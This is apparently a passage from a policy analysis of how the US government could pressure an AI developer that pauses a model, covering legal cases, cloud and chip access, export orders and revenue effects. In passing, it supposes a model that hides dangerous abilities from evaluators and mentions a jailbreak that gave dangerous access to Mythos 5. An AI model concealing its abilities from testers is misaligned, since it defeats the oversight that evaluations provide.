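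Explaining the pause to officials in private offers some protection, because Lin counted private explanations as speech. But much of her evidence of motive came from the officials' anger about publicity, so a developer that had spoken only in private would find it harder to prove that officials were punishing it for what it said.

A developer that pauses a model and publishes its evidence for doing so has a plausible claim under Lin's approach, especially if officials complain about the publication or retaliate far beyond their own purchases. The government would answer that it would have dropped any supplier that stopped delivering. This defense is stronger against a developer that pauses than it was against Anthropic, which was still delivering Claude. It would probably justify ending the contract, but it would not justify making other contractors boycott the developer, or telling an agency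 that had never used the withdrawn model to cancel its contracts for the developer's other products.

Under Katsas's approach, publication helps the developer very little, because the pause gives officials a reason for the penalty that has nothing to do with speech. A long record of public warnings could even hurt the developer. If officials had ignored those warnings for years and acted only when the model went offline, Katsas would presumably infer that they were reacting to the loss of the model.

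The developer would have a stronger case if the penalty came before the pause. Suppose it publishes test results showing that its model helps users design pathogens, and keeps the model running while it looks for a fix. The next day an official excludes it from new contracts for "alarmism". Because the developer has refused nothing, even Katsas would have difficulty finding a cause other than the publication. If two developers withdrew similar models and the department punished only the one that published its reasons, that would also be strong evidence that officials objected to the publication.

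## Could the government cut off a developer's cloud and chips?

An AI developer needs computing power to train a model, and more of it every time a customer uses the model. Most developers rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which fill data centers with specialized chips. Short of a seizure, no other government pressure could do as much damage as quickly as cutting off this access. The developer couldn't train its next model or serve its existing customers, whereas losing a Pentagon contract would cost it only some revenue.

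The government owns very little of this equipment, so it would have to act through the companies that do. Hegseth came close to this in February 2026, when he ordered every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic.

### Who supplies Anthropic and OpenAI

Both developers have spread their computing across several suppliers. The table lists the largest arrangements that the companies announced in 2024 and 2025.

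| Supplier | For Anthropic | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Primary cloud and training partner (November 2024) | $38 billion of cloud service over seven years (November 2025) |
| Google | Up to one million of Google's own AI chips (October 2025) | Listed as a cloud supplier (July 2025) |
| Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud service (November 2025) | $250 billion of cloud service (October 2025) |
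| Oracle | – | Over $300 billion of data-center capacity over five years (2025) |
| Nvidia | Chips, through Microsoft's cloud and others (November 2025) | A letter of intent for systems drawing 10 gigawatts (September 2025) |

The four cloud companies in the table also share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which dates from December 2022 and has a $9 billion ceiling. Nvidia supplies the military too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

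Using several suppliers protects a developer if one of them raises prices or runs short of chips. It offers much less protection against the Department of War, because the department is a customer of all of them.

But suppliers have reasons to keep a large developer as a customer. Anthropic has committed to spend more than three times as much with Microsoft alone as the Pentagon's cloud contract allows for the contract's four vendors combined. This is a rough comparison because Microsoft sells the government far more than that contract covers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic, so cutting it off would cost them sales and part of their investment.

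### The ban on "any commercial activity"

Hegseth's February 27 post barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately. Taken literally, this meant Amazon could no longer rent servers to Anthropic and Nvidia could no longer sell it chips.

The supply-chain statutes are much narrower, because they concern what the government and its contractors buy from a risky supplier. They don't stop anyone from selling to that supplier. When Amazon rents Anthropic a server, Anthropic is the customer, and nothing from Anthropic enters a military system. Hegseth's ban threatened Anthropic's computing power because it covered sales in both directions.

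The ban also conflicted with the rest of the post, in which Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Claude was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, an intelligence tool that Anthropic's partner Palantir helped build and that runs on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Palantir could hardly support Claude there for six months if they had to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately.

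Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did not answer the newspaper's requests for comment that weekend. Anthropic told its customers that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban. It said that a designation under Section 3252 could apply only to the use of Claude in Department of War contracts, and that ordinary commercial customers were unaffected.

The formal notices that arrived on March 4 were closer to Anthropic's reading than to Hegseth's post. The Section 3252 letter covered the use of Anthropic's products in the department's national security systems and did not repeat the ban on commercial activity. Amodei said the notice applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Fortune (2026).

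Microsoft was the first cloud company to comment, on Thursday, after a review by its lawyers, according to heise online's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Microsoft would keep offering Claude, including through its office software and its programming site GitHub, to every customer except the Department of War.

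On Friday a Google spokesperson said the company could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense and would keep offering Anthropic's products through Google Cloud. Amazon said the same day that its cloud customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026).

These statements were about selling Claude to customers. The companies said less about renting computers to Anthropic, but they could not have kept offering Claude for long if they had refused to deal with Anthropic.

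Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was friendlier to the government. Before the ban, he said the conflict was "not the end of the world", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic*. When asked on March 19 how Anthropic could have handled the negotiations better, he answered that "warning is good, scaring is less good", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). He later argued at a conference that private companies should not block lawful national security uses of AI, according to the financial news site Parameter. He sided with the Pentagon in that argument, but he did not say that Nvidia would stop supplying Anthropic.

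Nvidia could have lost a lot of business by obeying the ban. The Times of India's *How Anthropic vs. Pentagon puts billions at ‘risk’ for Nvidia* described Anthropic as one of Nvidia's biggest customers, unable to train or run its models at scale without a steady supply of chips.

The episode is only moderate evidence that cloud companies would resist a cut-off. They waited until the department had issued a narrower notice, then relied on their lawyers' reading of it, and none had to choose between Anthropic and their own military contracts. Companies that only used Claude acted more quickly, and several defense contractors had already begun switching to other AI providers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A contractor usually loses less money by switching models than a cloud company would by giving up a customer worth billions.

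### How the boycott ended in court

The department did not withdraw the post after it sent the narrower notices. At the first hearing in March, the judge asked the government's lawyer to accept an injunction against the boycott, and he refused, saying the department "will take action as needed". In April, four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that their members still did not know whether the ban was coming. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they asked whether a cloud platform hosting Claude alongside dozens of other models had to stop offering it to customers with no government connection.

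By the summer, government lawyers were no longer defending the ban. Parloff (2026), who followed the July 30 hearing live, paraphrased their lead lawyer in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* as saying that the ban was "no longer in case" and that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the procurement actions in the statute. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the post was still public and still told contractors not to deal with the company.

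The government also argued that the court should not review the ban. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can generally review an agency's action only if it is final, meaning the agency has made up its mind and its decision has legal consequences. Government lawyers said Hegseth could not have meant the ban literally because he had no power to impose it. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument, reasoning that it would let agencies avoid review precisely when they exceeded their authority.

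She also found that the ban had consequences even if nobody formally enforced it. The department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could punish a company for dealing with Anthropic by "quietly declining" to give it future contracts. Several law firms had already advised clients to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

Once Lin had decided that she could review the ban, striking it down was easy because the government had conceded that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business.

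The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September, but its ruling did not revive the boycott. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) predicts that the department will press contractors harder to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems and deliverables. But a cloud company that removes Claude from its military work can still rent servers to Anthropic.

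Officials could still apply this pressure informally. Someone at the department could phone a cloud executive and say that the company's relationship with a certain developer worries them. *NRA v. Vullo* bars officials from coercing a company to punish someone else's speech, but the developer would have to learn of the call and prove that it was a threat. If the developer had paused without explaining why, it might also have no speech to protect.

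### Export controls on chips and on models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export limits, and it took a $4.5 billion charge because of the new rule, mostly for unsold stock. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticized the rule to investors while taking care not to provoke the president.

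Chip export licenses don't directly affect an American developer that buys and uses its chips in the United States. They matter more if the developer expands abroad. OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi, for example, needs Nvidia chips that can't leave the United States without the government's permission.

The government could also use chip export licences to put pressure on a developer indirectly. Nvidia wants permission to sell in China, so it has a reason to agree if an official asks it to move an American developer down the waiting list. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Nvidia would also risk a lawsuit if it broke a supply contract at an official's request.

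Export controls can restrict what a developer does inside the United States when they cover the model itself. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) points out that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

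The order could apply inside the country because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers late that night, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. An online service would find it hard to check every user's nationality at a few hours' notice.

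RANE reports that the order came after Amazon gave the administration a report on a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that allowed dangerous access to Mythos 5. The White House was reportedly worried that China could access the model. If RANE is right, one of Anthropic's largest computing suppliers, which is also one of its investors, supplied the evidence that led to the shutdown. Amazon may have had good security reasons, but a government that wants to pressure a developer may find it easier to get information from the developer's cloud host than to get the host to cut off service.

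The controls lasted 18 days. In a June 30 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic then made both models available again, Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

This was legal compulsion, since Anthropic had to obey, but officials could use the same power as leverage by offering to lift an order in return for a concession. That would be an awkward way to end a pause, because an export order stops people from using a model and so has little effect on one the developer has already withdrawn. Officials would have to restrict the developer's other models until it restored the one they wanted. A court would probably ask what that condition had to do with exports.

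### Land, power and permits

A data center needs a site, a lot of electricity and often cooling water. Most American data centers stand on private land. Local governments control the zoning, and state regulators oversee the electric utilities. Some projects also need federal approval. A builder that fills in a protected wetland, for instance, needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of the Department of War.

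The federal government has more control when it owns the land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centers to companies that would bring enough new clean energy to power them. Trump revoked that order in July and replaced it with one meant to speed up permits. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to build AI data centers on about 3,100 acres across five of its bases.

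10 U.S.C. § 2667, the statute for leasing military land, requires a lease to let the government revoke it at any time unless the secretary finds that omitting this right serves national defense or the public interest. A company investing billions in a data center would presumably insist on omitting the right. Otherwise, the department that designated Anthropic could revoke the company's lease at any time.

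Federal officials have used this kind of power against a large private project. In August 2025 the Interior Department, citing national security among other reasons, stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm in federal waters near Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A federal judge let construction resume a month later, but the developer had paid for idle ships and crews in the meantime.

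Permits can therefore affect an American developer at home, but mainly its future growth, because refusing a permit for a new data center doesn't shut down existing ones. A developer that rents space in many buildings is also less exposed than one that depends on a single large site on federal land.

### Government shares and revenue claims

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. Two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The $8.9 billion for the stake came mostly from grants that the government had awarded Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but not yet paid. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

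A shareholder with those rights can't tell Intel which customers to serve. Intel also makes few of the chips that developers use to train their largest models, so a developer that lost access to Intel would still have most of the chips it needs. The deal matters more as an example of how the government can use public pressure and unpaid grants to get a chipmaker to accept terms it had not sought.

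That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. The government did not take shares in either company. The legal basis for the payments is doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to challenge the arrangement, but they wanted the licences.

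A claim on Nvidia's revenue gives the government no right to decide who gets the company's chips in the United States. But it may increase the government's informal influence, because Nvidia has another arrangement with officials that it would not want to lose.

### Government computers and priority orders

The government can also help a developer's rivals by giving them access to its own computing power. The Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and awards time on them to outside researchers, including companies, through programs such as INCITE. In October 2025 it announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

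That is a large machine for public research, but Anthropic's agreement with Google covers up to ten times as many chips. This comparison is rough because the chips are of different kinds. Time on such a machine might help a small developer a lot, but losing it would hardly affect a large one. Offering government computers to favored firms doesn't reduce the computing power available to a developer with private suppliers.

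The government could use the Defense Production Act to place a priority order with a cloud company for computers to run a rival's model for defense work. The order would legally bind the cloud company, but the developer that had paused might lose access to computers while it waited behind that order.

Something similar happened to a drug company during the Covid-19 pandemic. Horizon Therapeutics relied on a contract manufacturer, Catalent, to make Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020 Horizon announced a shortage of the drug because government-mandated vaccine orders had taken its production slots. Horizon lost production because it relied on another company's factory, even though it had done nothing to anger the government.

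A court would probably be less likely to accept a priority order whose real purpose was to punish a developer. The government would need a genuine defense use for the computers, but it could find one without much difficulty when the military wants more AI.

### A developer without computers can't resume

Suppose a developer stops training a model because its tests show that the model hides dangerous abilities from evaluators. The government wants training to continue and persuades cloud companies to take away the developer's servers. The developer then couldn't resume training even if it changed its mind, which defeats the government's purpose.

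The same problem arises with the other kinds of safety pause. If the developer has withdrawn a hosted model, cutting off its computers takes its remaining models offline too. If it has finished a model and kept it in-house, it needs computers to put that model on sale. In each case the government would also lose any service its agencies get from the developer's servers.

A cut-off can therefore end a pause only while it remains a threat. The developer has to believe that the government will cut it off if the pause continues, but won't if it resumes work. Anthropic's experience gives developers reason to doubt the second part, since government lawyers later implied that the company would have received the supply-chain designation even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

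The developer may also doubt that the government would carry out a cut-off. It would destroy the capability officials say they need and anger cloud companies that have invested in the developer. The one public attempt at a boycott lasted 27 days before a judge suspended it, and the main suppliers never carried it out. But a cut-off would do so much damage that a developer might give in even if it thought the risk was small, and its investors might press it to resume.

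A smaller threat could work better because the government could carry it out and still get what it wants. Officials might delay permits for a new data center or licenses for an overseas one, and offer to approve them once the developer resumes work. The developer would keep enough computing power to resume, but would fall further behind its rivals each month it held out. This pressure would be slower, but officials could more easily explain it as routine caution.

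The government could also carry out the full threat and move the computers to a rival. OpenAI rents from both Amazon and Microsoft, so either could offer OpenAI machines that Anthropic had been using, although software written for one kind of chip may need months of work to run well on another. The government would then get a capable model elsewhere, but the developer's own model would stay paused. The government would not get that model, because the right to use a server does not include a right to the previous customer's files.

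## How much does the pressure cost a developer?

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Yet the company told the California court that the government's measures could cut its revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. Most of that loss would have come from other customers, such as defense contractors, companies that sell to civilian agencies, and businesses that feared being associated with Anthropic.

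### What Anthropic told the courts

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's evidence of harm in its August order. Over one hundred business customers had contacted the company about the measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors raised similar concerns. Defense contractors reviewed their reliance on Claude, and many looked for a way to end it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute.

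Anthropic's forecast of a multibillion-dollar loss assumed that all the measures would stand. In that case, it expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the department. The company had a reason to make these estimates large, because it was seeking an injunction and had to show serious harm.

AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists much smaller figures for several individual deals, which Anthropic's executives described. One customer paused a $15 million deal and another cut a $10 million deal in half. Two financial firms refused to sign contracts worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel whenever they liked. Anthropic also lowered its forecast of annual recurring revenue from the public sector from over $500 million to about $350 million. AllMind's page is a secondhand summary,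 so the exact numbers may be inaccurate.

The disputed parts of those deals total $100 million, far less than the billions Anthropic feared, and most of that was on hold rather than lost. But the company sued only ten days after the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and a large business usually needs longer to replace a supplier.

The two financial firms were still willing to buy Claude, but they wanted to be able to cancel easily. A developer that agrees to such terms keeps the revenue for now but is less certain of next year's. Anthropic still considered this a risk in October, when it published the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra contractual protections.

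In April the D.C. Circuit saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic had presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The two assessments differ partly because they cover different restrictions. Anthropic's forecast included the contractor boycott and the government-wide cut-off, which Judge Lin had suspended by April. The D.C. Circuit was considering only the narrower exclusion.

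The harm also reached other companies. In a brief, TechNet and three other trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members that had to reengineer products to keep their defense work. A contractor that has paid to remove Claude from a product may be slow to put it back, even after a court rules for Anthropic.

### Three losses compared

Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $14 billion for February 2026. A run rate is a yearly figure projected from a short period, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the department spent the full amount allowed, the Pentagon agreement would bring in an average of $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of that run rate. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, all its contracts with government agencies together account for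 less than 1 percent of its revenue.

Suppose that contractors and other customers leave and Anthropic loses $3 billion a year, a figure chosen to fit "multiple billions". That is thirty times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement and about a fifth of the February run rate.

Losing cloud hosting would cost Anthropic even more. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). If the two companies stopped selling Claude and none of those customers bought it elsewhere, Anthropic would lose about $6.6 billion a year at the February run rate. If all its cloud suppliers also stopped renting it computers, Anthropic could hardly serve anyone and would lose nearly the full $14 billion.

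### When a firm gives way

A simple rule describes the choice. A firm gives way when

*chance that the government acts × chance that its action survives in court × loss > value of refusing*

The value of refusing includes avoiding the harm the firm believes it would cause by agreeing, keeping the loyalty of its staff and customers, and preserving its ability to refuse the next demand. Nobody can measure this value precisely, but in this example the firm is assumed to put it at $1.5 billion.

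A firm that wins in court still loses money while it waits. Over one year, the expected loss is therefore

*chance that the government acts × annual loss × [chance of surviving in court + (1 − chance of surviving in court) × months of waiting ÷ 12]*

The table applies this formula to the three losses. The probabilities are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of what the government would do. The one-month wait is close to the 27 days that passed before Lin's injunction. The seven-month wait is roughly the time between Hegseth's formal notice and the D.C. Circuit's final ruling, which went against Anthropic.

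| Threat | Annual loss | Chance the government acts | Chance it survives in court | Expected loss, court acts at once | After one month | After seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the direct contract | $0.1 billion | 100% | 100% | $0.10 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Drive away contractors and customers | $3 billion | 80% | 50% | $1.20 billion | $1.30 billion | $1.90 billion |
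| Cut off cloud hosting | $14 billion | 10% | 20% | $0.28 billion | $0.37 billion | $0.93 billion |

The firm refuses the government's demand if it stands to lose only the contract, even though the government is certain to end the contract and has every right to. Court delays don't change this, because there is nothing for a court to suspend.

When a firm could lose contractors and customers, its decision to hold out or give in depends on how quickly it expects a court to act. It holds out if it expects an injunction within a month and gives in if it expects to wait seven months. The break-even point is a wait of three months. A government that can keep a legally doubtful measure in force for half a year may therefore get what it wants before it loses the case.

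The threat to cloud hosting fails in this example because the firm doubts that the government will act on it. If the firm expects a one-month wait, it gives in once it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above about 40 percent. If it expects a seven-month wait, a 16 percent chance is enough.

The formula probably understates the danger of losing cloud hosting. It counts a one-month shutdown as a twelfth of a year's loss, but many customers would not come back after a month without service. It also leaves out the possibility that the firm runs out of money, and its owners might pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of that.

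By autumn, Anthropic could have survived for some time without revenue. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, based on the revenue and operating loss in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At that rate, the June reserves would have lasted about 22 months. The actual figure would differ because some of those costs are not cash payments and the company's computing bills are rising. One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

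Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, according to the news aggregator Particle News. It had much less money in February, so the same threat would have worried the company more then.

The rule also assumes that agreeing removes the whole expected loss. Anthropic's experience gives other developers reason to doubt that. Suppose a firm believes that agreeing would avert only two thirds of the loss. In the case of contractors and customers with a seven-month wait, agreeing would then save it about $1.27 billion instead of $1.9 billion. The firm values refusing at $1.5 billion, so it would refuse.

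### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

The day after the posts, Kahn wrote in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026) that the designation was "likely to crimp" Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's stated revenue run rate then passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. Run rates are easy to inflate, but the revenue the company later reported to regulators also rose steeply, from $4.59 billion in all of 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

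This growth does not show that the pressure was harmless. Lin's injunction took effect on March 26, so the costliest measures lasted less than a month. Demand for AI was rising across the industry, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. Its run rate rose by $33 billion between February and May, and at that pace it could have made up a loss of $3 billion in annual sales in less than two weeks.

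A shortage of computing power may also have hidden some of the damage. Particle News reports that demand had strained Anthropic's supply. When a customer leaves a company in that position, the company can sell the freed capacity to another customer who has been waiting. Losing the same customers would hurt more if it had spare capacity.

The Section 4713 exclusion is a better test because it stayed in force throughout. By mid-June the Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The company could evidently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but its results are much weaker evidence about whether it could have afforded the boycott.

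Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 47 percent to $16.96 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi points to stronger competing models, customers' complaints about how Anthropic retains data, and a seasonal dip. He does not mention the Pentagon. This is one commentator's judgment, and a boycott that never took full effect would be hard to detect in quarterly totals.

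The June export order did give customers a practical reason to use more than one supplier. Anthropic switched off two models to comply, and Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had not planned for this "had to scramble". Customers who add a second supplier may keep buying Claude but buy less of it.

### Investors and lenders

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) put investors' exposure in March at $60 billion. Investors still backed the company. The May funding round valued Anthropic at about $965 billion, according to Particle News, up from $380 billion in February.

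Anthropic also went ahead with its plans to sell shares. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1 and published the document on October 26, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. ITPro reported that the company expected to list in late November at a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Investors may have paid less than they would have without the dispute, but they clearly did not think it would ruin the company.

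Anthropic warned in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's order and the designation, Mint reports, and of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to Nolan. These warnings are a useful check on what Anthropic told the courts, because a company selling shares gains from making the harm look small, but shareholders could sue if it left out a serious risk.

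Borrowing and long-term computing contracts make losing customers more dangerous for a developer. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

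In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion. Losing $3 billion in revenue a year, or $750 million a quarter, would have reduced that quarter's revenue by only about 6 percent but, with costs unchanged, its operating profit by roughly three quarters. There is no public sign that a lender refused Anthropic credit or charged it more because of the designation.

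Outside shareholders will have little formal power to make Anthropic give way. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Shareholders who dislike a costly refusal can still sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who hold stock and make it harder to raise money.

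The share sale also gives the government a new way to cause delay, because Anthropic cannot sell the shares until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission takes effect. The commission reviews only whether a company has told investors what they need to know, and nothing suggests that it has held up the sale over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But a developer that urgently needs the money would have reason to avoid a fight with the administration while it waits.

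### Customers and staff gained by refusing

Refusing the Pentagon's terms also won Anthropic some public attention. Claude reached the top of Apple's free app ranking on February 28, the day after the posts, according to a news article reposted by LightSource. A free download brings in little or no money by itself, and the ranking does not show how many new users stayed or began to pay.

Business customers matter more to Anthropic's revenue. By September 30, over 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Better models and a booming market are a more likely explanation for most of this growth than admiration for Anthropic's stand, and the figures don't show how many customers joined because of the refusal.

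Defense officials seem to have believed that the refusal would improve Anthropic's standing with engineers. Axios reports that they saw Amodei's public statement as an attempt to impress the company's own employees and AI engineers at rival firms. They worried that it could "poison the well" for the department's future dealings with AI companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

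People who support a rival in court won't necessarily go to work for it. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, to roughly 5,300 people, but a company whose revenue is multiplying would hire quickly anyway. Its refusal to drop its limits may have done more to keep employees than to attract them. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Employees who joined for that purpose might have left if it had given in, though nobody knows how many.

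## Do firms give way to this kind of pressure?

By the end of April 2026, three of the four AI developers that received Pentagon awards in July 2025 had accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of their models, while the fourth, Anthropic, had refused. xAI agreed first, in a deal that became public on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. OpenAI followed on February 27, the day the ultimatum ran out, and Google agreed two months later.

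These agreements don't prove that pressure worked, because a company may just want the business. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google say they have the same red lines as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their agreements are therefore useful evidence of what developers with similar scruples do when refusing becomes expensive.

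### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28, publishes part of the contract. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but the models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

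The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract requires human control over a drone only if an existing rule already does. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. OpenAI says its contract fixes the weapons and surveillance rules as they stand today, so the department can't loosen the limits by changing its policies. The published wording supports this for one weapons directive, which the contract cites by its January 2023 date. The contract refers to other rules only by name or as "Department policy", so it is less clear that those are fixed.

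OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. The department can use it only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates the filters that check how people use it. OpenAI does not install the model on drones or other equipment in the field, and its security-cleared engineers work with the users. Anthropic had delivered copies of Claude that it could neither see nor change. Although OpenAI accepted the contract term that Anthropic refused, it kept some technical control over how the model is used.

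The department's acceptance of this arrangement is surprising, since its main objection to Anthropic was that no supplier should hold a veto. A filter that OpenAI controls could block a lawful request in the middle of an operation. OpenAI has not published any term that settles who would prevail if that happened. Warren asked Hegseth whether the department had offered other companies terms it did not offer Anthropic in February.

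OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines before it signed the deal, and many people thought it had abandoned them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

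On March 2 OpenAI announced new contract language in which the department agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys from brokers. The department also confirmed that defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. The change seems to forbid a defense office from using the model to track Americans through purchased phone-location records, which an ordinary any-lawful-use clause would allow.

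Critics were not satisfied. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. The word "intentionally" is one weak point, because the military can collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, but that OpenAI had published only a small part of it and other parts might undermine the guarantee.

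Still, three days after cutting Anthropic off for insisting on two limits, the department put in writing a limit close to one of them. It was evidently more flexible about surveillance than its ultimatum suggested. The public backlash may have helped OpenAI get the change, but OpenAI got it only after accepting the principle of all lawful uses.

OpenAI also said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI developer and had told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

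### Google and the agreements of May 1

News of Google's agreement broke on April 28, hours after more than 560 of its employees published a letter urging their chief executive to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The technology news site The Information reported the terms, which Reuters could not verify, though a source confirmed to Axios that Google had accepted "all lawful use".

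By this account, the two sides agreed that Google's system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". They also agreed that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and that it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Experts told Nolan that the language on surveillance and weapons does not bind the Pentagon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that on the available evidence the agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

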